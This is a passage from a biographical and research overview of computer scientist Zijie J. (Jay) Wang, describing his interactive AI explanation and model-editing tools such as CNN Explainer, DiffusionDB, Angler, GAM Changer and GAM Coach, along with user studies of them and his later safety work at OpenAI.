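# Zijie J. (Jay) Wang: career and research in human-centered AI

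## Education, career and present position

Zijie J. Wang, who goes by Jay, is a computer scientist who builds interactive software for inspecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems and changing how they behave. He made his best-known projects during his doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology. CNN Explainer teaches beginners how an image classifier works, and DiffusionDB is a public collection of AI-generated images with the instructions that produced them. GAM Changer lets experts edit a predictive model, and GAM Coach helps people see how to change a decision that went against them. Farsight warns developers about possible harms as they write instructions for a language model. Since August 2024, Wang has worked on safety at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

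Wang places this work in human-centered AI, which means designing AI systems around the needs, knowledge and values of the people who build them, use them or live with their decisions. *Designing Human-Centered AI Tools with Interactive Visualization*, a University of Maryland dissertation, describes such tools as amplifying human performance instead of replacing the human. In Wang's version, people should be able to understand a model and then steer it. In his talk slides, *Democratizing Human-Centered AI with Web-Based Visual Explanation and Interactive Guidance*, Wang includes students, everyday users and policy makers in the audience for this work, along with developers and researchers. Many of those people do not write code, and that has shaped almost everything he has built.

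### Wisconsin and a first image classifier

Wang completed his undergraduate studies at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2019. He studied computer science, statistics and mathematics, according to *Zijie Wang*, a machine-written profile on me.sh.

His research there dealt with cells, including T cells, which are immune cells that some cancer treatments remove from a patient, multiply in a laboratory and inject back. Only activated T cells kill their targets, so a laboratory needs to tell them from resting ones, preferably without staining or destroying the cells. In *Classifying T cell activity in autofluorescence intensity images with convolutional neural networks* (2019), Wang, Walsh and colleagues tried to do this using the faint natural glow of a molecule involved in metabolism. Almost any commercial fluorescence microscope can record this glow. The researchers had 8,260 images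 of single cells from six donors. Because cells differ from person to person, the researchers always tested a model on a donor whose cells were not used to train it.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) classifies images by sliding small grids of learned weights over them in successive layers. A small CNN trained only on the cell images averaged 89.5% accuracy across five donors. A much larger one, trained first on ordinary photographs and then on the cell images, averaged 93.6%. The team had set aside a sixth donor's images until the end. On those, the larger network made 24 errors in 2,051 predictions, which is 98.8% accuracy, but this result covers only one person's cells and came after training on five donors instead of four.

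The team also examined what the simpler models had learned. One model, which used only cell size and total brightness, classified about 80% of cells correctly but treated larger cells as less likely to be active, even though T cells grow when activated. Wang and colleagues traced the error to differences in cell size between donors and to the overlap between size and brightness. GAM Changer later addressed this kind of problem, in which a model is mostly right but for a partly wrong reason.

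### Polo Chau's group and the web browser

Wang entered Georgia Tech's PhD program in machine learning in 2019, with the School of Computational Science and Engineering as his home unit and Duen Horng "Polo" Chau as his advisor. According to Georgia Tech's *Thesis on Human-Centered AI Earns Honors from International Computing Organization*, Chau's group combines machine learning with visualization to make large datasets and models easier to understand and work with. Fred Hohman, an earlier student of Chau's, received his PhD in 2020 and later worked with Wang at Apple.

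Most of Wang's tools run as web pages so that people can open them from a link without installing anything or writing code. Browsers can now also handle heavy computation. In his slides, Wang cites TensorFlow.js, a library that lets CNN Explainer run a live neural network inside the page, and WebGL, a browser graphics standard that can draw millions of data points smoothly. Privacy is another advantage when the model runs on the user's machine. When Wang (2025) announced that his writing assistant Wordflow could run language models locally, he stressed that users no longer had to send sensitive text to an outside company.

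### Internships and Angler

Wang's Bluesky profile lists past internships at Google AI, Apple and Microsoft Research, without dates or mentors. His publications suggest a rough order. GAM Changer appeared in 2022 with four co-authors from Microsoft Research: Mihaela Vorvoreanu, Harsha Nori, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Rich Caruana. The first page of the 2023 paper on Angler, a tool for people who develop machine translation, carries the note "Work done at Apple" beside the names of Wang and Samantha Robertson, who contributed equally. Hohman is also a co-author. Farsight followed in 2024, and Google's People + AI Research team hosts it. It is reasonable to connect GAM Changer with the Microsoft internship and Farsight with the Google one, but this is inferred from the co-authors and the hosting.

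A large model can fail in more ways than any team has time to fix, so teams have to choose which failures to work on. For *Angler*, Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2023) first interviewed 13 machine learning practitioners at Apple about how they make that choice. When practitioners suspected a fault, they typically gathered similar examples into a small targeted test, called a challenge set in the paper, to see whether the model failed systematically. One interviewee had found, by showing an app to other people, that the model assigned any picture containing hands to the same category. The usual test data had hidden this because they contained the same spurious pattern as the training data.

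The choice is even harder in translation, because developers often cannot read the language their model produces and the professional translators who can judge it are expensive. Angler is meant to help a team decide which sentences to have translators check. It builds challenge sets in two ways.

The simpler way applies fixed rules. A number in the original should reappear in the translation, a question should remain a question, and the translation should not add swear words. Sentences that break the same rule form one set.

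The other way looks for subjects that users write about and the training data barely cover. Software first converts each training sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together, and then flattens these embeddings onto a two-dimensional map. Angler estimates how densely the training sentences fill each part of the map. A user's sentence that lands at point (x, y) receives a familiarity score:

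$$FA(x,y)=\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_H(x-x_i,\;y-y_i)\right)$$

Here n is the number of training sentences, (x_i, y_i) is the position of each one, and K_H is a bell-shaped function centered on that position, with its width set by H. A low score means the model was trained on little text like the sentence being scored. To save time, Angler computes the scores once on a 200-by-200 grid and then looks them up. It samples 50,000 sentences with the lowest scores, sorts them by topic and keeps the 100 largest topics. Finally, it adds training sentences with similar meanings, because only training sentences have trusted human translations to score the model's output against.

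A developer sees all the sets in a table, sortable by size, familiarity and translation score, and can open any of them to read the sentences. The paper describes a hypothetical case with a public English–Chinese model. An engineer notices a set about headaches with a poor translation score, reads its sentences, and sends it to translators. One of the sentences is "The fever burns you out", which the model translated into Chinese to mean that the fever will burn you to death.

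Robertson and colleagues then watched seven Apple employees use Angler on their own team's English–Spanish model, in sessions of up to an hour. Three were engineers; the others worked in design, analytics or product roles. All seven tended to rank sets by combining low translation scores, low familiarity and a small share of training data, although they knew that none of these signals was reliable alone. The rule-based sets were better for finding specific error patterns, and the topic sets got people thinking about what users needed the translations for. The researchers also offered a hypothetical budget of 2,000 sentences for expert review, but most participants resisted dividing it up in numbers, so the paper reports no allocations.

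The study had no comparison tool, and the team did not formally evaluate the automatically built sets. The study is good evidence of how specialists think when they have this information. Whether Angler leads to better translations remains untested.

### The dissertation

Wang defended his thesis on July 26, 2024. His committee members were Chau, Judy Hoffman, Munmun De Choudhury, Lauren Wilcox, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Rich Caruana, according to his home page. His dblp bibliography shows that all six had already published with him. Wilcox co-authored Farsight, and Vaughan and Caruana worked on both GAM Changer and GAM Coach, so the company collaborations contributed directly to the thesis.

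Wang (2024), in *Democratizing Human-Centered AI with Visual Explanation and Interactive Guidance*, divides the work into three parts:

- "Explain AI to Everyone" presents visual tools and datasets that help both novices and experts understand AI models and their effects.
- "Guide AI with Human Values" gives developers a way to correct a model's behavior, and gives people on the receiving end suggestions for changing an unfavorable decision.
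- "Democratize Human-Centered AI" places such practices inside the software that AI practitioners already use, with Farsight as the main example.

The third part addresses a problem Wang described when he received an award for the thesis in 2025. He told Georgia Tech that during his PhD and internships he had seen "a strong need for practical tools" for applying human-centered approaches to the design of AI systems. He said he wanted his own tools to fit into people's existing workflows, and that the award encouraged him to keep making easy-to-use tools.

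### Fellowships and awards

Two companies supported the doctoral work with fellowships, and most of the other honors came after the defense.

| Year | Awarding body | Honor |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | J.P. Morgan | AI PhD Fellowship |
| 2023 | Apple | Apple Scholars in AI/ML PhD Fellowship |
| 2025 list (announced December 2024) | Forbes | 30 Under 30 in Science |
| 2025 | ACM SIGCHI | Outstanding Dissertation Award |
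| 2025 | Sigma Xi, Georgia Tech chapter | Best PhD Thesis Award |
| 2025 | Georgia Tech College of Computing | Outstanding Dissertation Award |

The SIGCHI award is the most respected within his field. SIGCHI is the Association for Computing Machinery's (ACM) section for human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Under SIGCHI's *Outstanding Dissertation Award* rules, each department may nominate only one thesis a year, the student's advisor must make the nomination, and a panel of experts judges the thesis on its quality and impact. Wang was one of five recipients in 2025.

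In the abstract of his dissertation, Wang also counts four "best paper type awards" at conferences "like ACL, CHI, and FAccT", but he doesn't say which papers won them. Wang lists two of them on his home page. Farsight received a Best Paper Honorable Mention at CHI 2024, the main conference on human-computer interaction. MeMemo, a library for searching text collections inside a browser, received a Best Short Paper Honorable Mention at SIGIR 2024, a conference on information retrieval.

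The remaining two are inferred. *Queer In AI* (2023), a case study of a community organization, is the only paper that dblp lists for Wang at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, in the years around the thesis. He was one of several dozen co-authors. DiffusionDB is the most likely winner at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, where it appeared as a full paper in 2023.

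### OpenAI

Wang started his first full-time job, at OpenAI, on August 13, 2024, and moved to San Francisco. He calls himself a safety researcher on his home page, while the title slide of his talk on web-based tools lists him as a "Research Engineer".

Wang's GitHub profile, the latest source for his position, still listed him as a safety researcher at OpenAI in April 2026 or later. His profiles do not describe his projects there, and dblp lists no OpenAI paper under his name. The two 2025 conference papers it does list, Transformer Explainer and LLM Attributor, continue his collaboration with Chau's group.

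One small clue is *Euphony*, the OpenAI project pinned at the top of that GitHub profile. It is an open-source viewer that displays chat conversations and the session logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a browser. These logs are useful for training and evaluating models but hard to read in raw form, so Euphony lays them out as conversations that a person can filter, translate and edit. It closely resembles the tools Wang made as a student, but his part in it is unconfirmed, since pinning a project does not establish who wrote it.

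## Explaining neural networks and image generators, 2020–2023

Wang had trained convolutional networks on T cells as an undergraduate, and at Georgia Tech he began building tools to teach people how such networks work. *CNN 101* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) presented a prototype in his first year there. The same eight people developed it into CNN Explainer, which they released in July 2020.

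### CNN Explainer

CNN Explainer is a web page where learners can inspect every step a small CNN takes to classify a picture. The network sorts images into ten everyday classes, including pizza, koala and espresso, and gets about 71% right on images outside its training set. Learners can use the pictures provided or upload their own.

The opening view shows the whole network. Each neuron, or computing unit, appears as a small square colored by its output, and hovering over a square shows which earlier neurons feed into it. Clicking a neuron in a convolutional layer spreads out that part of the network and fades distant layers. An animation then slides the neuron's grid of weights, called a kernel, across each input. Another click shows the arithmetic for a single kernel position, using the network's real numbers.

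A made-up example shows what that last view explains. Suppose the kernel (right) lies over this patch of a one-color image (left):

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1&0\\2&1&0\\4&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The network multiplies each number in the patch by the weight in the same position and adds the products. The three rows give 3, 2 and 3, for a sum of 8. The network then adds a learned constant called the bias, here −1, to get 7. The next layer applies the function ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves 7 unchanged.

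This kernel responds to patches that are brighter on the left than on the right. If the patch were flipped left to right, the sum would be −8, the bias would lower it to −9, and ReLU would output 0. Repeating the calculation across the image produces a new grid that marks one kind of edge. In a color image, the network computes a sum for each of red, green and blue with a separate kernel, then adds the three sums before applying the bias.

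### What teachers and students wanted, and how they used it

Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) based the design of *CNN Explainer* on interviews with four university instructors who taught CNNs, followed by a survey of people who had studied the subject. They kept 19 of the 43 survey responses. Many respondents named the calculations inside the layers as their biggest difficulty, yet the feature they most wanted was a picture of the network's structure. Existing tools tended to explain one or the other. The team concluded that beginners needed help connecting the two, so learners using the tool reach the formulas only through the overview. However, more than half of the respondents were PhD students, and the survey did not reach people who had given up on the subject.

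The team left out how a network learns its weights, partly because training inside a browser would mean large downloads and slow progress.

To test the tool, the researchers watched 16 students use it in video calls of about 50 minutes. All but two were in master's or PhD programs, and on average they rated their knowledge of CNNs at about 2 out of 5. After a short introduction to CNNs and the tool, they explored freely while thinking aloud, with a checklist of features to try. Nine said they liked moving between the overview and the details. Average ratings were above 6 out of 7 on every question except whether the tool was easy to understand.

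Some students ran their own small experiments. One searched the web for difficult images and found one of a pizza topped with bell peppers. The network gave "bell pepper" a probability of 0.71 and "ladybug" 0.2, and he suspected that a red dot had led to the ladybug prediction. Another uploaded a photo of himself, which the network classified as espresso, and he traced the outputs backward to find out why.

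The sessions also exposed weaknesses. Students with less background needed more guidance, and one said he didn't know where to click at first. The animations were the most popular feature, but students reported understanding convolution only after they had also read the notes or opened the formula. Several could follow a calculation but didn't see its purpose. One asked why max pooling, which shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest value in each small area, doesn't keep the smallest instead.

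The study had no comparison group or knowledge test, so the evidence of learning consists of students' comments and the researchers' observations. Wang and colleagues called for follow-up quantitative studies.

The evidence that CNN Explainer reached many people is much stronger. In his thesis, Wang reports more than 360,000 users for CNN Explainer and WizMap together, and says that courses at Carnegie Mellon, Duke and the University of Tokyo use CNN Explainer. In 2025, Georgia Tech put the number at more than 436,000 visitors. These figures show that many people opened the page, but not how long they stayed or how much of it they worked through.

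### DiffusionDB

By 2022, people were using text-to-image generators without understanding why some prompts worked better than others. Many added stock phrases such as "trending on artstation" because other users did. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) gave researchers a record of this behavior. It contains 14 million images made with Stable Diffusion, each with the prompt and settings that produced it. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and refines it step by step to fit a prompt.

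Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, ran a public server on the chat platform Discord, where early users typed prompts and a bot replied with images. In October 2022, students at Georgia Tech exported the server's August messages. Their software split collages into individual images and matched every image to its prompt, settings, time and user. The collection has about 1.8 million different prompts, fewer than the number of images, because people often generated many images from the same prompt.

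The server banned sexual and violent images, and Stable Diffusion's filter blurred those it caught, but some got through. The team kept them and scored every prompt and image for how likely it was to be unsafe, so researchers could choose their own cutoff. The image scores cover only sexual content.

These scores are a weak filter. The team checked them by labeling 5,000 images and 2,000 prompts by hand. At a cutoff of 0.5, fewer than a third of the flagged images were unsafe. After correcting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that the detectors caught 67% of unsafe prompts but only 30% of unsafe images.

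About 98% of the prompts were in English. Many ran past the limit of 75 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which Stable Diffusion ignores the text. To find images that did not fit their prompts, the team used CLIP, a model that turns both texts and images into embeddings that can be compared directly. For a prompt embedding p and an image embedding g, the mismatch is the cosine distance:

$$d=1-\frac{p\cdot g}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

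The distance is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The average was 0.71, and the team examined 13,411 pairs more than four standard deviations above that average, or roughly 0.88 and higher.

Many of these failures occurred with unusual settings. One user asked for Superman but set the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt, to −1, and got a bowl of soup. About 1,100 bad pairs had settings close to the defaults, and most of their prompts were very short, not in English, or made up mainly of emoji. The method detects only mismatches, so it would not flag an ugly picture of the right subject.

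The prompts also contained evidence of misuse. More than 65,000 images came from prompts naming Donald Trump and more than 48,000 from prompts naming Joe Biden, some of them unflattering, such as one of a politician in handcuffs. Other prompts placed female celebrities in sexual scenes, which the researchers said could amount to nonconsensual pornography. They also found requests for false scenes that could serve as propaganda, including one of scientists putting microchips into a vaccine.

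These users had access before the public release and were probably enthusiasts, so beginners' prompts might differ. The collection has still been useful for studying what people ask image generators to make. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024), for example, examines gender stereotypes in all 1.8 million prompts and reports a demand for stereotypical depictions of both men and women.

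### Consent and harmful images

The team did not tell the Discord users that it was collecting their messages, and no ethics board reviewed the project. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both facts in their paper's data sheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made. Their main defense is that users had accepted the server's terms, which placed the images in the public domain for anyone to use for any purpose. The team also replaced usernames with hashes, codes computed from the names, and set up an online form where creators could withdraw images and anyone could report harmful ones.

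The terms address copyright better than privacy. Giving up rights to an image is different from agreeing to take part in research, and people can't withdraw from a dataset they have never heard of. Hashing usernames helps, but unless the team included a secret value in the calculation, anyone who knows a username can compute its hash and look up that person's prompts.

People who appear in the images had even less say, since they never accepted the server's terms. According to the data sheet, the risk of harm is minimal because the material was already public. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own examples of sexualized celebrities, which the dataset makes easier to find and copy. There was a good case for collecting the data, since researchers need real examples to document misuse and train detectors for fake images. An ethics review and a notice on the server would not have conflicted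 with that aim.

### WizMap

The DiffusionDB team drew maps of its 1.8 million prompts because nobody could read them all. *WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) developed this idea into a general tool for exploring embeddings. Like Angler, it draws a two-dimensional map with a dot for each embedding and contour lines where the dots are dense. Participants in the Angler study had wanted more context than the contours gave, so WizMap also labels regions and changes the labels as the user zooms, as an online street map does.

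To create the labels, the software divides the map into four equal squares and keeps dividing each square into four until the tiles are small. It pools the texts in each tile and picks words that are common there but rare in other tiles. Then it merges neighboring tiles and repeats the process, which produces broad labels for the wide view and specific ones for close-ups. Labeling 1.8 million texts at three levels took about 55 seconds on a laptop.

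In one demonstration, WizMap displayed 3.6 million embeddings from DiffusionDB, half of them prompts and half images. The prompts clustered densely around movies, while the images were sparser there and gathered around art portraits. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that Stable Diffusion may have struggled to produce photorealistic faces. They also note that the map's labels depend on tile size, and they left user testing to future work.

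### Later explainers and the evidence on learning

Other members of the Georgia Tech group led the explainers that followed. Wang is the fourth of ten authors on Diffusion Explainer and the seventh of nine on Transformer Explainer. Both run in a browser and use CNN Explainer's main design feature, an overview whose parts expand to show more detail when clicked.

Diffusion Explainer shows how Stable Diffusion turns noise into a picture. Generating an image in a browser took minutes at the time, so the tool uses precomputed results for 13 prompts and pairs each prompt with a slightly different version for comparison. In a study reported in *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023), 56 non-experts used both the tool and a popular blog post, and 44 preferred the tool. They rated its explanation of the guidance scale 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.91 for the blog post's. These results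 reflect participants' opinions and don't measure how much they learned, because the only quiz checked whether they had used the materials.

Transformer Explainer explains the type of network behind chatbots. It runs GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, in the browser and shows text flowing through the network as colored bands. Learners can type their own text and change settings such as temperature, which controls how predictable the next word is. The team added a step-by-step guide after early users reported trouble getting started. One of CNN Explainer's testers had also requested such a guide.

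Transformer Explainer is the tool with the best evidence that it teaches. Its paper (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in the version published in 2026. The researchers randomly assigned non-experts to the tool, a blog post or a video series, then gave everyone the same seven-question quiz. The final sample had 90 people, 30 in each group. Those who used the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either other group. People who watched the videos scored lower than the tool's users but rated their own understanding about as highly, which is a reason to distrust studies that rely on self-ratings.

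The result is limited to motivated learners, because the researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mostly for not engaging with the material. The quiz also came immediately after the material and covered broad concepts, not the detailed mathematics.

Two other studies from 2026 are less encouraging. For *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) asked 31 graduate students to try seven visualization tools for five to seven minutes each. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, where scores above 68 are above average, CNN Explainer scored 65.5 and Transformer Explainer 66.9. Their own tool, NeuroViz, scored highest, at 81. The comparison emphasized how networks train, which neither Georgia Tech tool shows, and the participants already knew the basics. The study measured their impressions of the tools but did not test what they learned.

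Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared Transformer Explainer with their own tool, PatchLens, which lets learners move pieces of a language model's internal state from one prompt to another. Among 61 non-experts, Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66 correct answers out of 13, and PatchLens users averaged 7.44. The difference was too uncertain to establish which tool taught more. The study also had no test beforehand and no group that used neither tool, so it couldn't measure how much either one taught.

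Only one of Transformer Explainer's 29 users wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with 21 of PatchLens's 32. Almost all the other prompts run in Transformer Explainer extended its default sentence. In the earlier experiment, Cho and colleagues had credited much of Transformer Explainer's success to hands-on experimentation, and many participants had praised the chance to enter their own text. The new result suggests that a text box alone is not enough to get learners to write their own prompts. PatchLens's tutorial showed learners several kinds of question to ask, and many reused those questions with their own content.

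Interactivity may also work better for some subjects than others. Lincroft and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that compared interactive lessons on four topics with static versions and with no lesson. The interactive lessons improved understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. Scores on language models fell in every group, including the one that had no lesson.

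## Editing models and changing their decisions, 2021–2023

The explainers show people how a model works without changing it. Between 2021 and 2023, Wang worked on GAM Changer and GAM Coach, two tools for people who want a different result from a model.

### The asthma error

In the mid-1990s, a large US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One system, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit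 would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew how to fix the asthma error in the networks, but they couldn't tell what similar errors the networks contained. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk of death.

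Caruana, who later served on Wang's thesis committee, returned to this problem with a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input. On records of 14,199 patients, the GAM reached an AUC of 0.854, slightly better than logistic regression or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The GAM had also learned the asthma error, but the error was visible in its asthma graph.

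Once the error was visible, fixing it still required writing code to adjust the right weights, which the doctors best able to recognize a dangerous pattern often could not do. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presented GAM Changer as a way around this obstacle. Wang and Alex Kale were interns at Microsoft Research, and the team included two physicians from NYU Langone Health.

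### Why one curve can change alone

For a yes-or-no outcome, a GAM has this form:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_k(x_k)$$

p is the predicted probability of the outcome, β₀ is a starting score shared by everyone, and x₁ to x_k are one person's values for each input. Each f is a shape function, a curve that gives one input's contribution at each of its values. The left side is the log-odds, which is the probability that the outcome happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, on a logarithmic scale. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and negative values mean less than that.

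Because the model only adds its curves together, an editor can raise the age curve between 81 and 87 without altering any other curve. The effect on the final probability still depends on the rest of the sum. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises one person's probability from 5% to about 8% and another's from 50% to 62%.

The drawback of this independence is that correcting the asthma curve doesn't fix similar problems in other curves. Caruana and colleagues suspected that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered predicted risk because those patients got earlier or more aggressive care. Many GAMs also contain a few terms for pairs of inputs, which an editor has to check separately.

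Wang's examples use a type of GAM called an explainable boosting machine, which divides each input's range into bins and learns a score for each bin. Medical researchers still use these models. In *Accuracy is not enough* (2025), Yagin, Aygun and colleagues applied one to sepsis risk in emergency departments.

### How GAM Changer works

A user loads a trained GAM and a sample of records into a web page or a computational notebook, a document that mixes code, results and notes. The tool draws one shape function at a time. The user drags a box around a suspicious stretch of the curve and chooses an edit:

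- Interpolation replaces the stretch with a straight line between its two ends.
- Alignment gives the whole stretch the score at its left or right edge, or its average score.
- The monotonic tool makes the stretch only rise or only fall, with the smallest changes that achieve this.
- Deletion sets the contribution to zero, which is the average for that input.

The tool then recalculates the model's accuracy for all the records, for those in the selected stretch, or for a group such as women. Another panel shows how the people affected by the edit differ from everyone else. The user can save each edit with a message explaining the reason for it, and can return to any earlier version. The user must review and confirm every edit before saving the finished model.

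The team tried this on the pneumonia model. Its predicted risk fell sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. Physicians feared that this drop would deny care to very old people, so the team raised the scores to match those of slightly younger patients. The tool showed that the edit mostly affected women, who live longer on average. The team also deleted asthma's contribution to the risk score. This was a cautious choice, since Caruana and colleagues say that people with asthma are at much higher risk if they are not hospitalized.

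### The sepsis model

One physician on the team had trained a GAM to predict whether a child would need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children at a large hospital, and the model had an AUC of 0.865. The physician edited the model on a video call with three other researchers.

The temperature curve had a peak at about 96°F, although there was no physiological reason for a child at 96°F to be in more danger than one at 95°F. The physician replaced it with a straight line from 95 to 96.5°F. Between 100 and 104°F, the curve was mostly flat but dipped near the end. Doctors may have been waiting to see whether medicine brought the fever down, which would have delayed sepsis treatment beyond the period the model covered. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate those children's risk, then used the monotonic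 tool to remove smaller dips between 104 and 105.5°F.

The risk curve for fast breathing fluctuated, but replacing it with a straight line would have erased a plateau that made medical sense, because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe somewhat fast without needing sepsis treatment. The team instead used the monotonic tool, which kept most of the plateau.

Many of the lowest blood pressure readings were probably measurement errors, but the physician still raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a prostate cancer model differently, because false alarms do more harm there.

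### Who decides that a pattern is wrong

In his talk slides, Wang lists four reasons to edit a model: to fix undesirable behavior, reduce unfairness, comply with regulations, or correct for mistakes in the data. These call for different kinds of authority. A doctor who can judge whether a temperature curve is plausible isn't necessarily qualified to decide what is fair.

The team also tested GAM Changer with seven data scientists who already used GAMs at work, four of them in finance. Each spent about an hour editing a model that predicted whether loan applicants would repay. All seven had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own models, and many already removed them by dropping inputs or retraining. Two had to do so because lenders must explain rejections, and applicants can't follow an explanation based on a strange pattern. Making a model easier to explain is a legitimate reason to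 edit it, but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

Participants disagreed about what to fix. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, and the researchers suggested raising those scores in their task list. Five participants thought the pattern made sense, since these applicants had little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought the model should not penalize people for having no debt. Another would not raise them without consulting finance experts.

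Participants rated the tool 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, and all seven gave it the top score for enjoyment. But they were volunteers from the online forum of a GAM library, and they worked from a task list that specified which edits to try. The study suggests that specialists want such a tool, but provides little evidence about whether they would find the right errors or fix them well.

Test accuracy alone also doesn't show whether an edit improves a model. The edit for patients over 100 reduced accuracy by only 0.0004, but it affected just 28 people in the sample of 5,000, and the edited model wrongly predicted death for two more of them, or 7% of the affected group. Test data can also share the training data's flaws, as one Angler interviewee found, so a safer model may score worse. Wang and colleagues therefore treat test accuracy as secondary and say the real measure is how an edited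 model performs in its intended use.

One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The team's safeguards are the live metrics, the reversible history and the final review. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these can't stop someone from deliberately introducing bias or manipulating predictions, and they call for research on auditing edits. An auditor can use the history only if the organization shares it. A lender could flatten the curve for a protected attribute such as sex while related inputs kept much of the same effect, so an audit would have to examine the model's decisions as well as its curves.

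### Hospital use and the Microsoft deployment

In 2022 the team planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor it over time. Whether this happened is unconfirmed. Neither the abstract of Wang's thesis nor Georgia Tech's 2025 article about it mentions hospital use.

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that kind of check on a different model, a commercial system tested independently at two emergency department sites, where its alerts prompted staff to meet about a child. A similar study of the edited model would need to compare it with the original to show whether the edits helped.

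In his thesis abstract, Wang describes GAM Changer as "deployed by Microsoft" without elaborating. This most likely means that Microsoft distributes it. The tool works with InterpretML, an open-source package for building and explaining models, and Microsoft Research's page for *GAM Changer* lists InterpretML as a related tool. This doesn't establish that Microsoft uses GAM Changer to edit its own models.

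### GAM Coach

GAM Changer gives control to people who build or approve models. Wang also wanted to give some control to the people those models affect. "We can't assume that developers can make the best decisions for everyone," he said in Georgia Tech's *Coaching Tool Guides Rejected Loan Applicants Toward Better Outcomes* (2023). In *GAM Coach*, Wang, Vaughan and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to algorithmic recourse, which means telling people what they could change to turn an unfavorable automated decision into a favorable one. Earlier methods mostly let developers decide which changes were realistic.

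An invented loan application shows the arithmetic:

| Part of the score | Now | After two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Income | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Credit use | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| Loan length | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Total (log-odds) | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| Approval score | 21% | 62% |

If the bank requires 50%, the applicant needs to gain at least 1.3. Improving credit use alone would be just enough, since it brings the total to 0. If the bank requires 60%, the applicant needs both changes.

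A real model may have dozens of inputs, each with many possible values. GAM Coach searches them with integer linear programming, a method for finding the cheapest combination of yes-or-no choices that meets a set of conditions. Leaving out the terms for pairs of inputs, the problem is:

$$\min\sum_{i,b}d_{ib}v_{ib}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i,b}g_{ib}v_{ib}\ge -S,\qquad\sum_b v_{ib}\le 1\ \text{for each } i$$

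S is the current total, here −1.3. The variable v is 1 if the plan moves input i into bin b, and 0 if it doesn't. Each move adds g to the log-odds and has a penalty d. The last condition allows only one new value per input. For numbers, the penalty is the size of the change relative to how much people in the training data typically vary. For categories, switching to a rarer option has a larger penalty.

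These costs are only guesses about what a person would find difficult, so users can adjust them. Marking an input "very easy" to change multiplies its cost by 0.1, "very hard" multiplies it by 10, and "impossible" removes it from the search. Users can also set an acceptable range for each input and limit how many inputs a plan may change. The tool offers five plans at a time. With about 120 inputs, a search took between half a second and three seconds on a laptop.

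In the paper's hypothetical case, Eve asks for $15,000, and one plan is to ask for $9,000 instead. She sets a minimum of $12,000 and limits plans to two changes. She is about to move into a condo she has bought, so she also marks switching from renting to a mortgage as very easy. One of the new plans is to make that switch and ask for about $200 less.

### What users chose

The researchers recruited 50 US crowdworkers to act as rejected loan applicants and kept the 41 who correctly answered at least half of a short quiz about the tool. Participants explored until they found a plan they liked, which took just under nine minutes on average. Thirty-three chose plans that reflected their own settings, and the other eight chose default plans.

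Participants' preferences varied widely. Six of the chosen plans came from users who had marked the loan amount as very easy to change, and nine came from users who had marked it as impossible to change. This is good evidence against using the same difficulty ratings for everyone. The evidence that people preferred personalized plans is weaker, because anyone who adjusted the settings also saw more plans. A comparison group that received more default plans would have separated the two effects. The participants also had no real loan at stake.

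Seven people reported suggestions that made no sense to them, such as asking for $13 more to get approved. Applicants can notice a bad pattern but cannot fix it. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers run GAM Coach on rejected cases before release, look for advice like this, and use an editor such as GAM Changer to correct the curves that caused it.

### Objections to recourse

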